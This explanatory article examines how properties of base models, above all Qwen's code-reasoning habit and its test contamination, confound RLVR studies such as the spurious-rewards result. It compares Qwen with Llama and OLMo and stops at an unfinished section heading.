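# Testing Language-Model Findings Across Model Families and on Models with Open Training Data

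## What is a base-model confound?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with rewards decided by a coin flip. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21 percentage points. The same training did not help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

Testing only the first model would have suggested that random feedback makes language models better at mathematics. Results from the other models show that the effect is specific to Qwen, or to something Qwen has in common with models nobody has tried yet. A base-model confound is a property of the base model (the model an experiment starts from) that produces or hides an effect, leading researchers to credit the result to their method. Such properties come from how developers make the model, and much of that work is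 invisible to the people who later experiment on it.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved parameters) that the previous one produced. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web text, code and scientific writing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

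Midtraining keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but switches to a smaller, more carefully selected dataset, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any phase between pretraining and post-training that has more specialised data than pretraining but still includes some general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists several aims for the stage, including new languages, longer documents and preparation for post-training.

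Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in their midtraining mix to prepare the model for later training. People often use "base model" to mean a model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Such a model may still have been trained on many instructions paired with good answers.

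Post-training covers everything after that. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Instruction tuning usually comes first, but the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on their largest model straight after midtraining and finished with a round of imitation training.

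A researcher who downloads a base model in the narrow sense inherits its pretraining and midtraining. One who downloads an "Instruct" version also inherits instruction tuning and often some reinforcement learning. The early stages cost so much that hardly anyone can avoid this. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors to make their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on the stages before post-training. By contrast, a single reinforcement-learning run in the coin-flip study took Shao and colleagues about 24 hours on eight processors. Academics therefore run the inexpensive last step themselves, starting from models that others have trained.

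### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The last step in the coin-flip study was a variant of RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training methods. Older methods used a second neural network, the reward model, to judge how good an answer was. RLVR uses a program instead, which might, for example, compare the model's final answer with the answer key and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues replaced this program with a random number generator and kept the rest of the setup. The same model gained 29 points when rewards were based on correctness, and random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain.

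Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It is easiest to follow with an example. The model writes eight answers to one question. Three are right and score 1, five are wrong and score 0, and the group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.625 for each right answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group, about 0.48 here, to put all questions on a similar scale:

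$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ the group mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The result, which researchers call the advantage, is about +1.29 for the right answers and −0.77 for the wrong ones. Training now adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the three above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in the other five less likely. Part of the method's appeal is economy. Older algorithms keep an extra network in memory to estimate how good an answer ought to be, and in GRPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the comparison with the other answers does that job.

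Much of this depends on the starting model. All eight answers come from the model itself, so training can only make answers it already writes more or less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so base models given the same training questions can learn from different ones.

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, and each update moves the model further from the version that wrote them. GRPO therefore has a clipping limit. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours (Shao and colleagues used 20 percent), that token stops contributing to the update. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The limit also affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from coin-flip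 rewards partly to this difference.

### Families, openness and contamination

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share most of their training data and recipe, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Members of a family tend to react alike. In the coin-flip study, the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models followed similar patterns across most of the rewards, and so did the two OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining data. That explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, a second model from the same family is a weak check on the first. The K2 Team trained four models of different sizes on one 22-trillion-token collection. Comparing them is useful for studying the effects of size, but it cannot show whether the collection itself is unusual.

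An open-weight model, such as Qwen or Llama, has parameters that anyone can download, but its developer keeps the training data private. An open-data model, which many people call "fully open", also comes with its training data and usually with code and intermediate checkpoints. OLMo and K2-Horizon are examples. Open-data models give researchers much more to examine. The K2-Horizon release contains 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints, while an open-weight release contains one set of finished parameters, or sometimes two or three, and whatever the developer chose to write about them.

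A model's training data is contaminated when it contains test questions, their answers, or close variants, such as a test problem with the numbers changed. Contamination inflates scores, and it can also distort experiments about training methods. If a model has already memorized the answers, a method that only gets the model to produce them will look like a method that teaches mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues complain that all the leading open work on RLVR starts from models with undisclosed pretraining or midtraining data, so nobody can rule this out. Contamination is only one possible confound. A method could also appear to teach mathematics if it draws out a useful reasoning habit that the model learned legitimately in pretraining.

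### What the confound confuses

The word "confound" is used slightly loosely here. In a textbook confound, the treated and untreated groups differ in something besides the treatment. A typical RLVR experiment doesn't have that problem, because the researcher compares a model with itself before and after training. The comparison is good evidence about that model. The problem arises when the write-up makes a general claim, such as "our method improves reasoning", without limiting it to the model tested.

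Write $\Delta(t, m)$ for the change in score when a researcher applies training method $t$ to base model $m$. It has two parts:

$$\Delta(t, m) = \alpha(t) + \gamma(t, m)$$

Here $\alpha(t)$ is the method's average effect across all the base models of interest, and $\gamma(t, m)$ is the interaction, which is how much the method's effect on a particular model differs from that average. Suppose there are only two models, and a method adds 20 points to the first and nothing to the second. The average effect is 10, and the interaction is +10 for the first model and −10 for the second. A researcher who tests only the first model will report a gain of 20 points, while one who tests only the second will report no gain. Both measurements are correct, but an experiment on one model measures only the sum of the average effect and the interaction, so it can't separate them.

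Running more random seeds or test questions on the same model doesn't remove the confound, because it only measures the combined effect of the method and the base model more precisely. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), which compares ways to choose training data for RLVR, has a small example. One rule for selecting questions did worse than uniform sampling on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (by 0.79 points), about the same on the 7-billion one and better on the 14-billion one (by 1.20). The differences are small and two of the three results are based on only three seeds each, so some of the variation is probably noise. But the 7-billion result used twelve seeds, and nobody could have predicted the results at the other two sizes, or in another model family, from those twelve runs.

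The confound can also hide an effect, which makes it hard to choose a base model. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studies how RLVR can teach reasoning strategies that fail on unfamiliar problems. It argues that a base model that is too weak will fail for lack of basic skill, while one that is too strong will solve everything, so the failure being studied never appears. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1 percent on the training type of problem after reinforcement learning, so the researchers replaced it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

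The researchers picked the model partly because the failure was visible in it. That is sensible if the aim is to demonstrate the failure, but it means the study can't show how common the failure is.

### Three strengths of claim

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. The weakest claim is "this happens in model M", which requires a proper control and enough repeats to rule out chance. Results from other models are irrelevant to it.

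The claim "this can happen in language models" is stronger, but one clean case is enough to establish it. The coin-flip result is a good example. A random reward can raise a mathematics score by 21 points, so a rising score does not by itself prove that the reward taught the model anything. That remains true however many failures to reproduce the result there are on Llama or OLMo. Safety researchers often need only this middle claim. If fine-tuning on a few bad examples can make one model broadly harmful, every developer has a reason to check their own models.

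The strongest claim is that something happens in language models generally, and an experiment on a single model can't establish this, however well it is run. Saying without qualification that a safety technique works is a claim of this kind. So is proposing a new reward for RLVR as an improvement on the old ones. Shao and colleagues list several such proposals whose evidence came mainly or only from Qwen.

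Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, states the general claim in terms of samples and populations. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and notes that nobody knows what a representative sample of such instances would look like. Psychologists have a similar worry about relying on Western, English-speaking volunteers, but they know roughly who makes up the wider human population.

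Trott also shows that a finding can generalize in one respect but not in another. He tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token over the training of small Pythia models. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. The models came in four sizes, with nine random seeds per size. The heads tended to emerge at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. The finding that they appear early in training therefore generalizes well within this group, but a claim that they sit in layer 3 would not. All the models had the same training data, so this is about the easiest test of generality possible.

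### How much research rests on Qwen

If researchers spread their experiments evenly over many families, single-family results would at least err in different directions. They don't spread them evenly. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched some 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used, as opposed to merely mentioned. Among papers from January to June 2026 that used several families, 62.1 percent included Qwen. Among papers that used a single family, 22.0 percent used Qwen, and that was half of all the single-family papers with an open-weight model. (Dunivin counts every Qwen generation as one family.)

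Other counts give a different impression. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, found Meta's models in 15,126 of 74,029 computational-linguistics papers from 2018 to 2026, and Qwen in 8,788. These totals cover the whole period, so they are weak evidence of which models researchers use now. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, put Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted models on the sharing site Hugging Face at 69 percent in February 2026, but that figure includes models made by hobbyists and companies as well as academics.

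Dunivin's single-family figure is the most relevant of these counts, but it includes papers that don't study language models. He treats single-family papers as a rough proxy for applied work, where the model may be a tool for sorting documents and the authors claim nothing about language models. The share of papers that draw a general conclusion from Qwen alone must therefore be smaller than 22 percent, and none of the counts measures that share.

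## What happened when random-reward training was repeated on Llama and OLMo?

Shao and colleagues compared five rewards, some sound and some useless, including the coin-flip reward that did so little for Llama and OLMo. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training in mathematics, partly because many earlier RLVR studies had used it. Then they ran the same training on other models.

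### Five rewards, ten models

Every run used GRPO on questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer scored 1 or 0. Only the scoring rule changed from run to run:

- Ground truth: 1 if the final answer matches the answer key. This is ordinary RLVR.
- Majority vote: before training, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the key, right or wrong.
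- Format: 1 if the answer puts something, anything, inside the box where Qwen's standard instructions ask for the final result.
- Incorrect label: the researchers kept only the questions where the majority-vote key was wrong, and gave 1 for matching the wrong key.
- Random: 1 with probability one half, whatever the answer.

The last two are spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated or opposed to correctness, and so is the format reward on a strict reading. (Shao and colleagues class it as "weak".)

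Shao and colleagues suspect that rewarding incorrect labels is partly useful for two reasons. The incorrect labels are answers the model itself often gives, so many are close to the correct answer and the reasoning behind them may be largely sound. The model also earns the reward only when its response contains a final answer that the grading program can find.

The random reward has neither feature. Most of Qwen's answers are right, so most of the rewarded ones are too, but this doesn't explain the gains, because GRPO subtracts the group average. An answer that misses the reward is therefore pushed down, and right answers miss it as often as wrong ones do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether the reward probability was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one group of 16 answers in 63 contains a rewarded answer, so roughly one question per training batch changes the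 model. At a probability of zero, nothing happened, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

The main test was MATH-500, the 500 problems from the coin-flip result. The researchers also used questions from two American school competitions, the AMC and the much harder AIME, and averaged scores over eight attempts at each question.

Eight more models then went through the same training, bringing the total to ten with the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Four were Llama 3 models, in base and Instruct versions at both 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The last two were OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is the same model after instruction tuning.

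### The scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500. It gained 29.1 points with ground-truth rewards, 27.1 with majority-vote rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect labels, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with the format reward. Most of these gains came within the first 50 of 300 training steps, though the gain from random rewards took longer.

The order of the last three means little. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post that accompanied the first release of the results, co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format, the opposite order. In both sets of figures, every reward helped by a wide margin.

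OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 percent and gained 15.5 points with ground truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 percent and gained a little over 7 points with each of the two informative rewards, ground truth and majority vote. The other nine results for these two models in the paper's opening chart range from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 11.5.

Rewarding correct answers raised MATH-500 scores in all three model families, although by very different amounts, but only Qwen models improved with nearly any reward. Tests on Qwen alone would not have shown this difference. General-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the extra mathematics training, also improved with most rewards, by up to 34.4 points from a starting score of 41.6 percent. The random reward helped smaller models less. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from it and gained only 4.9 points on the AMC questions.

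The first version of the paper reports that format, incorrect and random rewards each improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by exactly the same amount on AMC as on MATH-500. This is probably a copying error, so only the direction of the AMC results is safe to use.

AIME is more informative because two years of results can be compared. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with ground-truth rewards and just over 10 with each of the format, incorrect and random rewards. On the 2025 questions, which were released after all the models, ground-truth rewards kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is between one and two questions.

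Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen saw in pretraining, so training with bad rewards would have less existing knowledge to draw out. The same pattern would appear if questions from the older tests had been in Qwen's training data. Either way, a researcher who tested only on MATH-500 would have overestimated the effect of the random reward, even for Qwen.

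### Two published methods on other models

Shao and colleagues designed the five rewards themselves, and nobody was proposing random rewards as a practical training method. To test whether the problem also affected real proposals, they reran two published methods on all ten models.

The first, test-time RL, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. It treats the model's majority answer to each question as correct, so the answer key changes as the model changes. The second, one-shot RL, trains repeatedly on a single question with its correct answer. Both had shown large gains on Qwen and did so again. One-shot RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 26.0 points, close to the gain from training on thousands of correctly labelled questions. With few exceptions, neither method helped Llama or OLMo.

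These results are good evidence that the two methods don't transfer as published, but weaker evidence that no version of them would work on Llama. For test-time RL, the researchers used the original settings throughout and did little tuning for the new models, because of the cost. For one-shot RL, they gave every model the same training question, although the method's inventors had said that different models might need different ones. They also left out the original method's entropy term, which affects how varied the model's answers stay.

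These choices can change the results a lot. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 percent in the rerun of one-shot RL, while the checkpoint released by the method's inventors scores 71.2 percent. If a different set-up can lower the score by 16 points on a model where the method works, the set-up could also be part of the reason Llama didn't improve.

Majority voting should also depend on the model, because it supplies a good answer key only if the model's most common answer is usually right. Lambert makes this point in Interconnects, writing that majority voting may be sound for models such as Llama if they are reliable enough to begin with.

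### Code reasoning

When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program. It then wrote the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. It had no means of running the program, so it produced those digits by predicting one token after another.

Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning, and they count it by searching answers for the word "python". Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained the word. Under the format and incorrect-label rewards, the share rose to about 90 percent within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly and reached 95.6 percent.

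The habit goes with success. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time. For answers without code, the first version of the paper gives 28.0 percent in its introduction and 35.0 percent in a table. The overall score settles which is right: if 65 percent of answers are 60.9 percent accurate and the total is 49.4 percent, the remainder must be about 28 percent accurate. (The same sum works for the other three models in the table, so 35.0 is probably a slip. It happens to be the percentage of answers that had no code.)

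This gap doesn't prove that code causes better answers, because the model may use code more often on easier questions. To test this more directly, the researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" and measured the score again, without any training.

| Model | Answers with code, normal prompt | Score, normal prompt | Score, Python prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
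| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half as much as full training on correct answers did, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's number of correct answers by more than half.

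The training runs support the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions by whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code to answer them before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3 percent of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78.7 percent.

The pattern is clearest with the random reward, which made the model use code more often but did not make it better at solving problems in code. After 150 steps, it used code on 410 of the 500 questions, up from 325. Accuracy rose from 23.9 to 69.0 percent on the questions where it switched to code, but fell from 61.2 to 57.8 percent on those where it had used code all along. By this count, the switched questions account for about four-fifths of the net improvement.

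With ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers, Qwen's code use rose at first and then fell to 237 questions after 150 steps, while its accuracy in plain language improved. Random rewards did not produce that improvement, even though the overall gains from the two methods were only 8 points apart.

Two further experiments changed the reward. In the first, any answer containing "python" earned a reward of 1, and within 20 training steps Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 percent of its answers. Its test score rose, as did that of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, while other models improved little. In the second, answers earned a reward only if they met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the incorrect-label reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500 and lost only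 some of its benefit on the harder tests.

Code reasoning therefore explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. The researchers found at least one other behaviour of the same kind. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a reward that only penalised text repeated more than ten times also raised their scores. The same reward had no effect on most other models' scores and lowered some.

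Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gains from random rewards to the clipping limit in GRPO, which they argue reinforces whatever a model already does often. This helps only if the model's frequent behaviour also works well, and Llama had no habit of writing code for clipping to reinforce.

### Differences inside the Qwen family

The table also shows a problem with treating "Qwen" as the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2 percent of its answers, more than the mathematics model did, but its answers with code were right only 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those without. When training improved this model, 93.9 percent of the gain came from questions where it had stopped using code.

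So two models from one family improved under the same rewards for opposite reasons. A researcher who saw only the scores would have counted the second as a successful replication of the first. The improvement in score did replicate, but it would have been misleading evidence for any explanation based on code.

Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code unprompted, but its score rose by 10 points when the prompt forced it to, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 19.4. The two models share the same pretraining data, and Shao and colleagues say they are unsure why the results differ. This difference fits poorly with their conjecture that models in a family behave alike because of their data. Shared data may make similar habits more likely, but it evidently doesn't determine how well a model of a given size can use them.

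A reward that ignores or opposes correctness can also help an OLMo model if it discourages a habit that lowers the model's accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98 percent of its answers, and those answers are right only 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers in plain language. The format and incorrect-label rewards made this model worse. When the researchers added the condition that an answer must contain no Python, the same two rewards produced gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

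### The comparison models were weaker

Models from different families can also differ in ability. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4 percent, so a sceptic could argue that random rewards draw out knowledge in any model that has enough of it, and that OLMo 2 had too little. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models benefit more from spurious rewards because they retain more knowledge from pretraining.

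Two comparisons count against this as a full explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started nearly level, at 36.2 and 36.8 percent, but the Qwen model improved with all five rewards and the Llama model with only two. At the bottom of the range, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 3.0 percent, below OLMo2-7B, and still improved clearly with the format and incorrect-label rewards.

Neither pair is well matched, though. The Llama model is five times larger than its Qwen counterpart, and Meta had already post-trained it, which may have left fewer easy gains. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly any reward.

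The starting score is also an unreliable measure of ability. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's usual prompt with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, its score rose from 49.4 to 68.8 percent, within about two points of its score after training with random rewards. The 49.4 percent therefore understated what the model could already do, and choosing a Llama model with the same starting score would not match the two on ability.

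The replication therefore doesn't prove that Qwen's data makes it different. Separating the effects of data, ability and earlier post-training would require models that differ in only one of the three.

### The recommendation and its reception

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues warn in a box that new RLVR rewards should be tested on diverse models, but elsewhere they write "should possibly". In the February 2026 revision, they drop this qualification and stress validation across diverse models "rather than relying on a single de facto choice". They also add that large gains on Qwen may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

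In the summary for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues also recommend including a spurious-reward run as a negative control, meaning a run that should show no effect unless the suspected confound is present. A model trained with a new reward then has to outperform both the untrained model and one trained with random rewards.

Of the two recommended checks, a random-reward run can expose the confound even for a team with only one model, and a test on a second model family shows whether the method works beyond the first. In their talk slides, Shao and colleagues also say that open training data matters for research, and neither check replaces it. For example, they conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math reasons in code because it saw many worked solutions containing code during pretraining, but they cannot confirm this without access to Alibaba's data.

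Lambert writes in Interconnects that he loves the Qwen models and that the finding "just makes them messier to do science on". He thinks researchers should repeat results on more open models instead of dwelling on one model's oddities. Ettinger and colleagues have since run a random-reward control on Olmo 3.

Most of the later debate was about causes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the results to contaminated tests, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that this paper and several others reported starting scores that were too low. None of these objections justifies going back to testing on Qwen alone, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeats the advice to test various models.

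*Mirage or Method?* (2025) extends the comparison from mathematics to logic puzzles and complicates the simple division between Qwen and other models. Spurious rewards helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two of the kinds of puzzle tested. The model used almost no code before or after training, so code reasoning can't explain those gains, and neither can membership of the Qwen family. The failures on Llama that Shao and colleagues report are in mathematics, so a claim that spurious rewards don't work on Llama would need to be limited to mathematics.

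## Had Qwen memorised the tests, or was there another cause?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why coin-flip rewards helped Qwen and did little for Llama and OLMo. Qwen may have seen the test questions during pretraining. GRPO's clipping limit may reinforce existing behaviours that happen to improve Qwen's answers. Qwen's starting scores may have understated its ability, which would make any recovery look like learning. Or Qwen may have been better at mathematics than the comparison models.

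Several of these explanations could be true together. A model could have memorised the answers, fail to produce them because of an awkward prompt, and start producing them once training had countered the prompt's effect. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not necessarily evidence against the others, although some of the papers argue as if it were.

### Completing a test question from its opening words

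*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination without access to Alibaba's data. The researchers gave a model only the beginning of each test question and let it continue. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given that opening, Qwen2.5-7B produced the exact ending, "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?", and then solved the problem. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors, with five answer choices.

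The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most important result is that no model completed any question from the two newest tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, when shown 60 percent of the text. Guessing how a question ends therefore can't explain Qwen2.5's completion rate of 54.6 percent on MATH-500, which is strong evidence that it had seen many of the older questions. Guessing does work to some extent when models see 80 percent of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, and Llama completed three.

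Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also often answer MATH-500 questions without being given the full text. It answered 72.2 percent correctly with the full text and 41.2 percent when given only the first 40 percent of it. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 questions right in both conditions. On AIME 2025, it got five right with the full text and none with the first 40 percent.

The comparison with Llama is less informative for answers than for completions. The researchers stress that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 2.4 percent of MATH-500 from the first 60 percent of each question, but this base model correctly answered only 1.6 percent when given the full questions, so its score could hardly fall. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison because it correctly answered 43.6 percent of the full questions, and its score fell to 15.0 percent on the shortened ones. Some of the missing endings are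 probably easy to guess, but Llama may also have seen some of the questions in training.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. The Qwen3 base models completed 32.0 percent of MATH-500 at 8 billion parameters and 43.6 percent at 14 billion. After Alibaba's post-training, the same two sizes completed 5.8 and 7.4 percent, not far above Llama. Post-training probably taught the models to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, rather than erasing the questions. The completion test is therefore much better at detecting contamination in a base model than in an Instruct version.

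### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

Evidence that Qwen memorised test questions doesn't prove that memorisation produced the gains. To test whether the two were connected, the researchers wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate problems that no model could have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes using the four basic operations. One five-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592.

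They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Because the model would almost never match such a decimal exactly, they replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a sliding one:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the true one (they also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). An answer of 100.2 when the truth is 100 earns about 0.90.

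Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if mathematical strength were the reason, random rewards should also have helped on clean problems.

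Long arithmetic is a poor stand-in for competition problems, which weakens that conclusion. A competition problem usually has a short answer that follows once the solver picks a good method, and much of Qwen's gain from random rewards came from switching its method from plain language to code. A long calculation leaves little choice of method and requires every step to be accurate, so the model may have no unused ability for a random reward to bring out. The researchers also changed the training questions and the test together, which makes it harder to tell which change removed the gain.

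New competition problems are a better check for memorisation. Spurious and weak rewards did little for Qwen on AIME 2025 and raised its score on LiveMathBench only slightly. Both results are consistent with contamination, but they might also occur because a model has less unused ability on harder questions.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in a familiar question. Simple recall explains this less well, because a memorised answer would then be wrong. But when someone retells the same problem as a different story, the model stops using code. It seems to have learned these kinds of problem and their usual wording, which is somewhere between memorising answers and having general mathematical skill.

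Random rewards can also raise scores on freshly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 on synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. At an early midtraining checkpoint, coin-flip rewards raised the average score by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5 percent. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

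The effect was unreliable across twelve midtraining checkpoints. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Still, the model could hardly have memorised answers to questions that a program had just generated, so a random reward can produce large gains even when the test isn't contaminated. OLMo 2 was also one of the families in which Shao and colleagues found no such gains on MATH-500, so contamination may still explain much of Qwen's gain on that test.

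### Looking for the memory inside Qwen

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. They began with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of an answer after reading the question and the earlier tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

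$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a lower perplexity means the model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average.

Over 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers (their perplexity fell) but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions (its perplexity rose). In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Qwen formed a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakened its general grasp of language.

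They then tried to locate the shortcut. They copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying the feed-forward blocks, where researchers think much factual knowledge is stored, recovered more than copying the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. The researchers propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of the answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in this part of the network also raised or lowered the gains on tests they considered contaminated.

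The neuron experiment is good evidence that this part of the network contributes to the gains. It is weaker evidence that the gains consist of memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model began to solve because it switched to code would also meet that definition.

Llama is also a weaker control than it appears, because spurious rewards hardly improved it and there was little recovered accuracy to trace to any layer. A contaminated model that did not improve, or an uncontaminated one that did, would make it much easier to distinguish the effects of memorisation from those of improvement.

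Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, as one of their two main contaminated tests because scores on it changed so much under spurious rewards. But in the partial-question test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 questions from 60 percent of the text. The model might remember the answers without remembering the wording of the questions, but better formatting or a better method would explain a large gain at least as easily.

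Memorisation may not be the only cause. On LiveMathBench, correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved performance on the same questions, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting or to ability the model already had. They also found that Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so using the newer generation doesn't avoid the problem.

### What coin flips do to GRPO

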